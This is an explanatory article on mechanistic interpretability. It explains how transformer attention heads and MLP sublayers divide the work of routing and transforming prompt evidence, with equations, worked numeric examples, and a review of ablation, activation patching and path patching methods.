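# How transformers turn evidence in the prompt into answers: the roles of attention and MLP layers

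## How a transformer carries a prompt to an answer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. A program uses the scores to pick one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many requests depend on material in the prompt, such as a contract to quote from, conflicting reports, or two numbers to add. The network has to find the relevant material, move it to the position where it predicts the next word, and use it to score the candidates.

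Each layer of a transformer has two sublayers, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). A common account in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the components of a trained network do, is that attention finds information and brings it to where it is used, while the MLPs choose the words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the division similarly, with attention routing information between positions in the text and MLPs computing on what has arrived at one position. The half about attention goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which described attention as moving information, based on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The half about MLPs goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva,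 Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which interpreted the MLPs of one 16-layer model as a store of memories, each pairing a pattern in the text with words likely to follow it.

Neither study tested the two halves against each other. Later researchers have, mostly by ablation (switching a component off) and activation patching (copying its output from one run of the model into another). A reader needs a few definitions and about five equations to follow their findings.

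### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. They come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about fifty thousand entries. An embedding table then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Pythia-410M, a small open model often used in this research, each vector has 1,024 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

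The vector at each position then passes up through the layers (24 in Pythia-410M), and every sublayer adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Since sublayers only add, an early layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this to free up room in the residual stream.

Each token position has its own stream, and the model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position only. So if the prompt names the right answer thirty tokens earlier, the model has to move that information to the last position.

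Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer. In the standard design the layer does two things in order:

$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}_1(x_1), \dots, \mathrm{LN}_1(x_i)\big)$$

$$x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(x_i')\big)$$

LN stands for layer normalisation. It shifts and rescales a vector to a standard size, then applies a learned scale and offset, so that a sublayer never receives an input that is far too large or too small. LN changes only the copy that goes into the sublayer, not the stream itself.

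The brackets contain each sublayer's input. Attention takes in the streams at every position up to $i$, while the MLP takes in only the stream at position $i$.

### What an attention head computes

An attention sublayer consists of several attention heads that run side by side, 16 per layer in Pythia-410M, and its output is the sum of theirs. The output of a single head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

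where $x_j$ now means the normalised stream. The head takes the stream at each position $j$, multiplies it by a matrix $W_V$ to get a short vector (the value, 64 numbers long in Pythia-410M), and multiplies that by $W_O$ to bring it back to full length. Then it adds the results up, each in proportion to an attention weight $A_{ij}$. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head always delivers an average of what it reads, never a total. The condition $j \le i$ means that a head can look back in the text but not ahead.

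The weights come from two further matrices. One turns the stream at the current position into a query, the other turns the stream at each candidate position into a key, and the match between the two gives a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query. The right-hand formula, the softmax, turns scores into weights.

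In the prompt "The parcel is in the garage. The parcel is in the", a head at the final "the" might give "garage" a score of 3, the first "parcel" a score of 0, and every other position a score low enough to ignore. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^0$ is 1, the weights are 20.1/21.1 and 1/21.1, or about 0.95 and 0.05. The head then adds 0.95 of what it reads at "garage" and 0.05 of what it reads at "parcel" to the final stream. Raising both scores by 7, to 10 and 7, would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend on the gap between the scores. They also depend on the number of competing positions. If twenty positions scored 0 instead of one, the weight on "garage" would drop to 20.1/40.1, or about 0.5, even though its score would still be 3.

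The four matrices fall into two pairs. The query-key pair, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, sets the attention weights, which determine where the head reads. The output-value pair, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two pairs are separable. If the attention weights are held fixed, each source position's contribution depends only on the content of that position, and the whole head is a linear function of its input. A head can therefore go wrong by reading the wrong place or by writing the wrong thing from the right place, and an attention weight of 0.95 on "garage" rules out only the first error.

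Many models encode word order in the queries and keys. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that does this with rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score between two tokens therefore depends on the distance between them. The rotation is not applied to the values.

Layer order also limits what a head can read, as Beckmann and Queloz mention in a footnote. A head in layer 3 reads the streams at earlier tokens as they stand at layer 3. If the stream at "garage" only acquires a useful feature in layer 10, no head before layer 11 can read it.

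### What an MLP computes

An MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix that makes it longer, usually four times longer, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to size. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, with the constant terms left out,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_m f(x \cdot k_m)\, v_m$$

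Each key $k_m$ is a pattern that the incoming vector may match, and each value $v_m$ is a vector that the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to the match. These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike the keys and values of an attention head, which are computed from the prompt. The function $f$ makes the response selective. With the common choice called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a value contributes nothing unless its key matches well enough. Without $f$, a single matrix could replace the two matrices.

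In a hand-picked example from Geva and colleagues, a key in layer 15 responds to text such as "But when bees and wasps resemble", and its paired value promotes the word "each". Of the 50 training passages that activated this key most strongly, 68% continued with "each". Across the upper layers, however, the word a value promoted most matched the actual next word of its key's strongest passage at most about 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance but leaves most of the pairs unexplained. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

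MLPs also hold most of the parameters in each layer. With a stream of length $d$, a layer's attention matrices hold about $4d^2$ numbers and its MLP about $8d^2$. Across all layers of Pythia-410M, that is roughly 100 million for attention and 200 million for the MLPs.

The common account rests on the fact that attention is the only sublayer in a standard transformer that moves information between positions. The MLP, the normalisation and the final scoring step all work on one position at a time. Without any attention heads, the final stream in the parcel example would depend only on the word "the" and its place in the sequence, however large the MLPs were. This follows directly from the equations, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

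The equations don't guarantee the other half of the account, that only MLPs change information. Attention's $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices can also alter the information they carry. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this, and call MLPs the "primary locus" of such computation because of their size. The boundary between carrying information and changing it needs its own definition.

### Layers that run both sublayers at once

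"Attention first, then MLP" describes the equations above, but plenty of models do not follow them. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, computes both sublayers from the same input and adds both results:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_1), \dots, \mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big)$$

Models use this design because it is faster. Black and colleagues, who adopted it for GPT-NeoX-20B, report a 15% gain in throughput, measured in an earlier codebase, with comparable training loss. (Their model normalises the two inputs separately because of a coding mistake that they noticed too late to restart training.) The Pythia models, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released for research in *Pythia* (2023), use the same design at every size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

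In a parallel layer, the MLP cannot use what the attention heads in the same layer have just fetched. If a head in layer 5 brings "garage" to the final position, the first MLP that can use it is in layer 6. Pythia models use parallel layers, so the output of their last layer's heads goes to the scoring step without passing through any MLP, whereas in the standard design it still passes through one. A large share of the experiments on attention and MLPs use Pythia models, and describing layer 12 as an attention step followed by an MLP step can be wrong for them.

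### Logits and the logit difference

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the final position and compares it with one output vector per vocabulary entry. The resulting scores are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

Experimenters rarely want fifty thousand numbers. They choose two candidate tokens and subtract:

$$\text{logit difference} = \ell(\text{answer}) - \ell(\text{rival}) = \log\frac{p(\text{answer})}{p(\text{rival})}$$

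*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses the second equality, which holds because the softmax divides every token's score by the same total, and that total cancels. A difference of 0 means the two tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favor of the answer.

The logit difference depends a good deal on which rival token is chosen. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, gave Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in" and got a probability of 0.499 for "the", 0.079 for "Spain" and 0.069 for "a". The logit difference for "Spain" is therefore about −1.8 against "the" but about +0.1 against "a". The logit difference also doesn't measure how likely the two tokens are overall. It is 0 whenever they are equally likely, whether each has a probability of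 one half or one in a million.

### Four kinds of question

In-context evidence is information in the prompt that bears on the answer. A learned association, by contrast, is a fact or word pattern stored in the weights during training. Questions that depend on in-context evidence differ in how much the network must process that evidence, and most of the research studies four kinds of question.

| The answer is | Prompt | Answer | A rival |
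|---|---|---|---|
| stated in the text | "The parcel is in the garage. The parcel is in the" | garage | kitchen |
| weighed from several reports | "The item is open. The item is not closed. The item is closed. Do more reports support open than closed?" | yes | no |
| computed from the text | "347 plus 285 equals" | 632 | 622 |
| in conflict with training | "In this story the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. In this story the Eiffel Tower stands in" | Rome | Paris |

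A model can answer the parcel question by copying one word from the prompt, so this is the case that best supports the idea that attention carries information to the answer and little else needs to happen.

The weighing prompt is a shortened version of a task from Li and colleagues, who use sixteen reports. They mix plain and negated statements so that a model can't find the answer by counting the words "open" and "closed". "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support open, so the experimenters can keep the two words equally frequent overall. Each report provides a little evidence, and none contains the answer "yes".

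In the addition example, the prompt contains all the evidence but not the answer, 632, so the model can't copy it. It has to compute the sum, either by adding 7 and 5, carrying the 1, and so on (without that carry, the result would be 622), or by some other method. The common account is that the MLPs do this computation.

In the Eiffel Tower example, the model could again answer by copying from the prompt, but its weights favour another word. The same kind of conflict can arise when no fact is involved, as in Chen and colleagues' example of sentences that end in "John gave a book to". An earlier mention of Mary makes "Mary" the better continuation, but the frequency of "to the" in English favours "the".

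The boundaries between the four are not sharp. For example, deciding whether nine reports out of sixteen make a majority is a kind of arithmetic, but only experiments can show whether a network does it by counting the reports or by averaging them, so that the result leans toward the majority.

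## What counts as routing and what counts as transformation

Every component first multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix. An attention head uses $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, an MLP uses its keys, and the final scoring step uses its output vectors. Each component therefore gets weighted sums of the stream's entries, which suggests a test for whether the stream expresses something in usable form. Let $x$ be the normalised stream at a given position. We call a feature of the prompt readable at that position, over a stated set of prompts, if there is a vector $r$ and a threshold $t$ such that $r \cdot x > t$ for every prompt in the set that has the feature and $r \cdot x < t$ for every prompt in the set that doesn't.

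- A component **routes** a feature when the feature is already readable at another position it reads from, and the component makes it readable at the current position. Choosing which position to read is part of routing.
- A component **transforms** when it makes a feature readable that was not readable at any position it reads from, nor in the sum over those positions.

Pooling counts as routing under the definition's clause about the sum. Suppose each of sixteen reports already carries a readable +1 if it supports "open" and −1 if it supports "closed". A head that attends equally to all sixteen outputs their average, which is 2/16, or 0.125, when "open" leads nine to seven. The average is above zero exactly when "open" leads, so pooling alone makes the majority readable.

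Working out which way a single report points is harder, because "not" reverses it. Let $o$ be 1 if the report uses the word "open" and 0 if it uses "closed", and let $n$ be 1 if it contains "not". Suppose a head has already carried $n$ to the position of the last word, so that the stream there holds both numbers. A report supports open when exactly one of the two is 1. For a reading $w_1 o + w_2 n$ to detect this, $w_1$ and $w_2$ would each have to exceed the threshold $t$, while 0 and $w_1 + w_2$ would have to fall below it. But if 0 is below $t$, then $t$ is positive, and two numbers that each exceed $t$ add up to more than $t$. So no such reading exists. An MLP with two neurons can produce the feature:

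$$\mathrm{ReLU}(o + n) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(o + n - 1)$$

This equals 1 when exactly one of $o$ and $n$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. That is transformation in the strict sense.

Whether a task requires transformation depends on the set of prompts. If no report in the set contains "not", the evidence word alone shows which answer the report supports, so the task requires no transformation.

### Three claims of different strength

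People who say that attention routes and MLPs transform may mean any of three things. The first is that only attention can move information between positions. This is true by construction in a standard transformer, as the layer equations show.

The claim that trained models mostly use attention to move information and MLPs to compute with it is empirical. Training could have produced models that work differently, and how well the claim holds may vary between models and between tasks. Beckmann and Queloz make a claim of this kind when they call MLPs the "primary locus" of computation.

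Attention can transform information as well as route it, and an MLP can change what gets routed, so the two jobs are not strictly divided between the sublayers. Some of the cases below are counterexamples to a strict division, and others only look like they are.

### Attention that changes what it carries

A head multiplies whatever it reads by $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $M$ for the product $W_O W_V$. It could turn the direction for "France" into the output vector for "Paris", so that a head reading "France" raises the score of "Paris". This looks like transformation, but under the definition it isn't. If a later component can read a feature from $Mx$ with the vector $r$, then it could have read the same feature from $x$ with the vector $M^\top r$, because

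$$r \cdot (Mx) = (M^\top r) \cdot x$$

A fixed matrix can re-encode what was readable, or discard some of it, but it can't make anything new readable. Re-encoding still matters a lot, because the final scoring step uses fixed output vectors, and "France" in its original form would not raise the score of "Paris". So a head can raise the score of the right word without transforming anything, and showing that a sublayer raises that score is not enough to show that it transforms anything.

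A head is linear when its attention weights are held fixed, but the softmax computes those weights from the prompt, so the head multiplies one function of its input by another. Two heads can use this to solve the negation problem without an MLP. Let $s$ be +1 for "open" and −1 for "closed". At the report's last word, the first head gives its own position a score of 5 if there is no "not" and −5 if there is. It gives the first token of the prompt, where it reads a zero vector, a score of 0. Its weight on its own position is then 0.993 without "not" and 0.007 with it, and it writes $2s$ times that weight. The second head always reads its own position and writes $-s$. The total is about $+0.99s$ without "not" and $-0.99s$ with it, which is positive exactly when the report supports open.

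Theorists who want to study MLPs on their own have to limit what attention can compute. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a one-layer model with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, partly because non-linear attention could also capture the non-linear relations in the task, which would make it unclear what the MLP had contributed.

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, took the point to its limit and proved that attention heads can replace an MLP entirely. Their construction uses one head per neuron. It works for the activation function SiLU, defined as $x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is now the single number that a neuron receives. The head may attend to only two places, the current token and an added "bias token". It gives the current token a score of 0 and the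 bias token a score of $-x$, so the softmax puts a weight of

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-x}} = \sigma(x)$$

on the current token. The head reads the value $x$ there and 0 at the bias token, and its output is $x\,\sigma(x)$. For $x = 2$, that is 0.881 times 2, or 1.76. The value matrices then write this number in the direction in which the neuron would have written it.

The match is exact for SiLU. The error per neuron is at most about 0.02 for GELU, another common choice, and can be made arbitrarily small for ReLU. The conversion uses one head per MLP neuron, so it would add 4,096 heads to each layer of Pythia-410M, which currently has 16. It also requires an unusual restriction on which positions each head can attend to. Huben and Morris show how to build this restriction into the query-key weights instead, but this introduces small errors and, by their own account, behaves poorly in training.

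These heads use the equations of attention but function as MLP neurons, and none of them moves information from one word of the prompt to another. The proof shows that attention can work this way, but not whether training ever produces such heads. It still means that a component's function can't be inferred from its type alone.

### MLPs that change what a later head reads

Beckmann and Queloz say that attention determines which feature is most relevant in a given context. The softmax makes the final selection, but every earlier MLP can influence it, because the queries and keys are computed from residual streams that include those MLPs' outputs.

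The head in the earlier example gave "garage" a score of 3 and "parcel" a score of 0, so it put about 0.95 of its attention on "garage". Suppose that an MLP in an earlier layer, working at the position of "parcel", adds a vector that raises the match between that position's key and the head's query by 6. The scores are now 3 and 6, so the weights swap to about 0.05 for "garage" and 0.95 for "parcel", and the head moves mostly information from "parcel". The MLP changed what the head moved without moving any information between positions itself. An MLP at the final position could do the same by changing the query.

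In such a case, the MLP makes a feature readable at one position (transformation), the head's query-key pair uses that feature to choose where to read (routing), and its output-value pair carries the content. An experimenter who switches off the MLP will see the head read the wrong word, and could wrongly conclude that the MLP stored the right one.

### Networks with no attention at all

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Researchers often attribute it mainly to attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained networks without attention on small synthetic in-context learning tasks. In the regression task, each input contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = x_i \cdot \beta$ plus noise, followed by a query $x_q$, and the network has to predict the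 matching $y_q$. The vector $\beta$ is new for every input, so the network has to infer it from the pairs rather than memorise it.

Given enough training compute, plain MLPs, transformers and MLP-Mixers (networks that alternate MLPs across the different dimensions of the input) all came close to the best achievable error. But plain MLPs did worse as the number of examples grew, and beyond 26 they failed to learn the task in context. The Mixers stayed near the optimum even on very long inputs. On a classification task, plain MLPs did about as well as transformers at every length tested, and on relational reasoning tests borrowed from psychology they did better with less compute. Tong and Pehlevan leave open how MLPs would compare at scale on real-world tasks.

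These experiments are consistent with the claim that only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, where the MLP sublayer receives one position at a time. A plain MLP that predicts $y_q$ from a set of pairs has to take in all the pairs together, and a Mixer contains MLPs that run across positions, so both can combine positions without attention. The experiments are evidence against the broader belief that learning from examples in the prompt requires attention, but they provide little evidence about how a transformer divides the work between attention and MLPs.

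### Context as a change to the MLP's weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues prove in *Learning without training* (2025, revised June 2026) that adding context to a prompt has the same effect on a layer's output as changing the weights of its MLP. This result seems to give the MLP a larger role.

The core of the proof is short. Fix one layer and one token. Let $a$ be the MLP's input when the model sees the token without the context, and let $a + d$ be its input when the context is there. Let $W$ be the MLP's first matrix, whose rows are the keys. With the context, the MLP computes $W(a + d) = Wa + Wd$. To get the same result from $a$ alone, we need a change $\Delta W$ to the matrix with $\Delta W\, a = Wd$. One choice is

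$$\Delta W = \frac{W d\, a^\top}{|a|^2}$$

because $a^\top a = |a|^2$, which cancels the denominator. Hence

$$W(a + d) = \left(W + \frac{W d\, a^\top}{|a|^2}\right) a$$

for any $d$ at all, as long as $a$ is not zero. Everything after $W$ in the MLP receives the same vector in both cases, so the MLP's output is also the same.

To check it with numbers, take $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$. The left side is $W(1, 1) = (1, 2)$. On the right, $Wd = (0, 2)$ and $|a|^2 = 1$, so

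$$W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying this by $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 2)$ again.

The change has rank one, meaning that it is a single column times a single row. Other changes would work too. For example, adding the matrix with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ to $\Delta W$ gives the same result in the example, because that matrix sends $a$ to zero. Dherin and colleagues single out their version because it has the smallest sum of squared entries and doesn't change the response to any vector perpendicular to $a$.

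The stream also carries $a + d$ past the MLP through a skip connection. Patching $W$ restores the MLP's output, but the stream still lacks $d$, so Dherin and colleagues add $d$ to the MLP's output bias, the constant vector that the MLP adds in its last step.

In a whole network, the patches are computed layer by layer, starting from the bottom. The token enters the first layer as the same vector with or without context. Once the patches make the first layer's output without context match its output with context, the second layer also receives the same vector at that token, and so on to the top. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the layer outputs with patches matched those with context to about one part in a million. Each token needs its own set of patches, so a program that used them to generate text would have to recompute them at every step.

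Dherin and colleagues prove this for layers that normalise after each addition. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to layers that normalise before each sublayer. If $f$ is the MLP's full input without context and $g$ its full input with context, both after normalisation, the condition is $(W + \Delta W) f = W g$, and the same trick solves it. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), which shares three authors with the original paper, covers models without biases. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, who wrote it, tested their patches on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with it. With 16-bit arithmetic, agreement was as low as 87.5% until they switched to a more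 numerically stable version of the patch.

### From the identity to "the MLP does the learning"

It is tempting to conclude that in-context learning happens in the MLP. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. At a given token and layer, the context reaches the MLP only as a shift $d$ in its input.
2. Any such shift has the same effect on the MLP's output as a change to the MLP's weights.
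3. A change to weights in response to examples is learning.
4. If a computation has the same output as one in which the MLP learned, then the MLP did the learning in the actual computation.

The first premise follows from the layer equations and the second from the identity. The third depends partly on how we define its terms. Dherin and colleagues show that the patches for successive tokens can be written as steps of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. But they note that the same is true of any sequence of additive weight changes, given a suitable loss, so they offer further evidence. In a model with linear attention and hand-chosen weights, the patch equals one step of gradient descent on squared error. In a trained one-layer transformer, the patches lowered the error on a regression task much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two kinds of update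 pointed in similar directions.

The fourth premise fails. Suppose two models solve the same regression task. In one, the attention heads do all the fitting and pass the MLP a finished prediction. In the other, the heads pass on the raw examples and the MLP does the fitting. The identity gives both models an MLP patch of the same form, because it holds for any $d$, regardless of where $d$ came from or how much computation produced it. It holds even for a network with random weights. The same algebra works for any matrix that multiplies the shifted vector, including the matrix of output vectors in the final scoring step, which no one claims learns the task.

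Suppose a head writes "garage" into the final stream through the skip connection, and the MLP's output doesn't depend on it. Then $d$ is the "garage" vector, and the patch adds it to the MLP's bias, attributing the head's contribution to the MLP. The problem is starker in parallel layers like those of GPT-J, where the MLP never receives the output of the attention heads in its own layer. Goldwaser and colleagues' construction for these layers still assigns the whole change in attention output to the MLP's parameters. They also note that infinitely many patches fit and that, in theory, the last layer alone could absorb the entire context. The method therefore can't show where an effect arose.

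Most of what Dherin and colleagues claim is too weak to support the argument. They call an update "implicit" when the hardware never performs it. The model runs its ordinary computation, and the output equals what a different, imagined computation would produce. They contrast this with mechanistic work that traces the actual computation. They compare it to studying a step-by-step algorithm through a continuous process that approximates it, which is a respectable way to learn about the algorithm. Goldwaser and colleagues also state that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning procedure. But when discussing related work, Dherin and colleagues call rank-one updates "the mechanism by which transformers implement in-context learning", which their own definition of "implicit" doesn't support.

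In one experiment, they replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network of similar size, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. With attention, each further example changed the implied weights less and less, as one would expect of a learner that is settling on an answer. With the recurrent network, the changes stayed erratic. The identity holds in both cases, so the difference must come from the output of the layer before the MLP rather than from the MLP itself.

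### Stating the division of labour so that an experiment can test it

Only the empirical claim remains, and "attention routes and MLPs compute" is too vague to test. A testable version, with invented numbers, might read: "In Pythia-410M, on two-sentence prompts like the parcel example, replacing the outputs of all heads in layers 10 to 16 at the final token with their averages over unrelated prompts cuts the logit difference from 4 to 0.5. Doing the same to the MLPs in those layers cuts it only to 3." This version specifies the model, task, token position, layers and intervention, and changing any of them could change the result.

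The model matters because an MLP receives different inputs in parallel and sequential layers. The task matters because a head can answer the parcel question by routing and re-encoding alone, while reports containing "not" require a transformation. That transformation may well happen at the word "closed", many tokens before the answer. An experimenter who switches off MLPs only at the final token would leave it intact, and might report that MLPs hardly matter for the task. Similarly, an experiment restricted to layers 10 to 16 would miss an MLP in layer 4 that shapes what a head in layer 12 reads.

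Replacing a head's whole output removes the effects of both where it read and what it wrote. To separate them, an experimenter can hold the attention weights at their values from one prompt while the head reads its content from another. If the answer changes with the content, the output-value pair carried the difference between the prompts. If the answer changes only when the attention weights change, the difference lay in where the head read, and an earlier MLP may have caused it.

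## What ablation, patching and attribution measure

Ablation and patching both replace a vector inside a running model. The experimenter picks a component, such as an attention head or an MLP, and one or more token positions, then replaces the component's output at those positions before it enters the residual stream. The later layers run as usual, and the experimenter compares the final logit difference with that of an unmodified run. The methods differ in where the replacement vector comes from and which run receives it.

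### Ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another prompt.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can give quite different results for the same component. Suppose a head always adds 2 to the logit difference between "garage" and "kitchen", plus 0.5 if the parcel is in the garage or minus 0.5 if it is in the kitchen. On a garage prompt, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 2.5, but 2 of that is the constant part, which doesn't depend on where the parcel is. Mean ablation over equal numbers of garage and kitchen prompts lowers the difference by 0.5, and resampling from a kitchen prompt lowers it by 1.

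*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. It also warns that ablation tends to push a model further from its normal operating conditions than swapping in values from a matched prompt does.

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so an ablation needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zero-ablate a chosen set of components, then a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs, and compute

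$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the chosen set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If the intact model gets 90% of questions right, 81% without the random set and 36% without the chosen set, necessity is (81 − 36)/90, or 0.5.

### Activation patching

Patching takes its replacement values from a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs of the model:

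1. In the clean run, the model receives "The parcel is in the garage. The parcel is in the", and a program records the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the same prompt with the evidence changed, for example with "attic" in place of "garage".
3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but the program overwrites one component's output with the value recorded in the clean run.

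Recovery is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes. Writing LD for the logit difference,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the difference between "garage" and "kitchen" is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, because "attic" favours neither. If patching a head raises the corrupted run's difference to 3, recovery is 3/4. Recovery can also be negative or greater than 1.

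The formula can mislead when the corrupted prompt favours the rival answer. With "kitchen" in place of "garage", the corrupted difference might be −4. A patch that only destroyed the model's ability to choose between the two words would bring the difference to 0. Recovery would then be 4/8, or 0.5, even though the patch had restored no information about the garage. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit separately to catch this.

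An experimenter can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This is resample ablation with a carefully matched prompt, and the natural score is the share of the gap that the patch opens:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Denoising patches a component's output from a clean run into a corrupted run, to test whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches the component's output from a corrupted run into a clean run, to test whether the clean output it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

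"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than usual. Li and colleagues point out that high recovery doesn't prove that the patched heads could produce the answer by themselves, because all the other components keep running during a patched run.

### How good practice developed

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a version of patching that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the key words for similar ones ("The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum") and found that the two methods could identify different components. They recommended swapping words because noisy embeddings never occur in training and may disrupt the network's normal behavior. They also preferred measuring the logit difference to measuring the probability of the right answer. If corruption has pushed that probability close to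 zero, it can hardly fall further, so heads that lower it go undetected.

Their third concern was patching several adjacent layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, patching five or ten neighbouring MLPs together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. Such a result applies to the whole group, so it is a mistake to attribute it to the middle layer.

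Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the components patching finds depend on how the two prompts differ. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. A component that detects that the answer should be a place behaves the same way for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so patching between those two prompts can't find it, even if the model depends on it heavily.

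Later researchers have refined the scores. Besides Li and Subramani's random controls, Li and colleagues measure how an intervention affects the contrast between two kinds of prompt rather than the answer to one of them. Let $\Delta$ be the average logit difference on one kind minus that on the other, and let $\Delta^{\text{abl}}$ be the same contrast after ablation. Their removal score is

$$1 - \frac{|\Delta^{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}$$

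Suppose the logit difference is 4 on garage prompts and −4 on kitchen prompts, so that $\Delta$ is 8. The head from the earlier example contributes 2.5 on garage prompts and 1.5 on kitchen prompts. If nothing else changes, zero-ablating it leaves logit differences of 1.5 and −5.5. The contrast is now 7, so the score is 1/8. The head's constant contribution of 2 cancels out, so the score measures only the part of its output that depends on the evidence.

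For patching, they replace each selected head's output with its average over prompts of the opposite kind, in both directions. If $\Gamma$ is the resulting change toward the opposite kind, the recovery score is

$$1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

When the contrast is 4, a change of 3 scores 0.75, as in the ordinary formula. A change of 6 means the patch has overshot, so it scores 0.5 rather than the recovery of 1.5 that the ordinary formula would give.

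### Following a route between components

A patch to an early component normally affects everything downstream of it. Path patching restricts the effect to one chosen receiver. To patch the path from head A to MLP B, an experimenter takes B's input in the corrupted run and swaps only A's contribution:

$$x_B^{\text{path}} = x_B^{\text{corrupted}} - a^{\text{corrupted}} + a^{\text{clean}}$$

B computes its output from this input. The experimenter then reruns the corrupted prompt with B's output replaced by this one, while every other component still receives A's corrupted output.

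Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to separate two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. Suppose patching A raises the logit difference by 3 in each of two models. In the first, A affects the answer only through B, so the path through B contributes 3 and the direct path to the output contributes 0. In the second, A contributes 2 directly, and B amplifies A's effect by adding 1.

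Attention knockout blocks a route between token positions. The experimenter sets a head's attention score for a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its weight becomes exactly zero. The head's other weights grow because they must still sum to 1. In the parcel example, knocking out "garage" raises the weight on "parcel" from 0.05 to 1, so the head writes about twenty times as much of the wrong word. A fall in the logit difference can reflect the loss of "garage" or the extra weight on "parcel".

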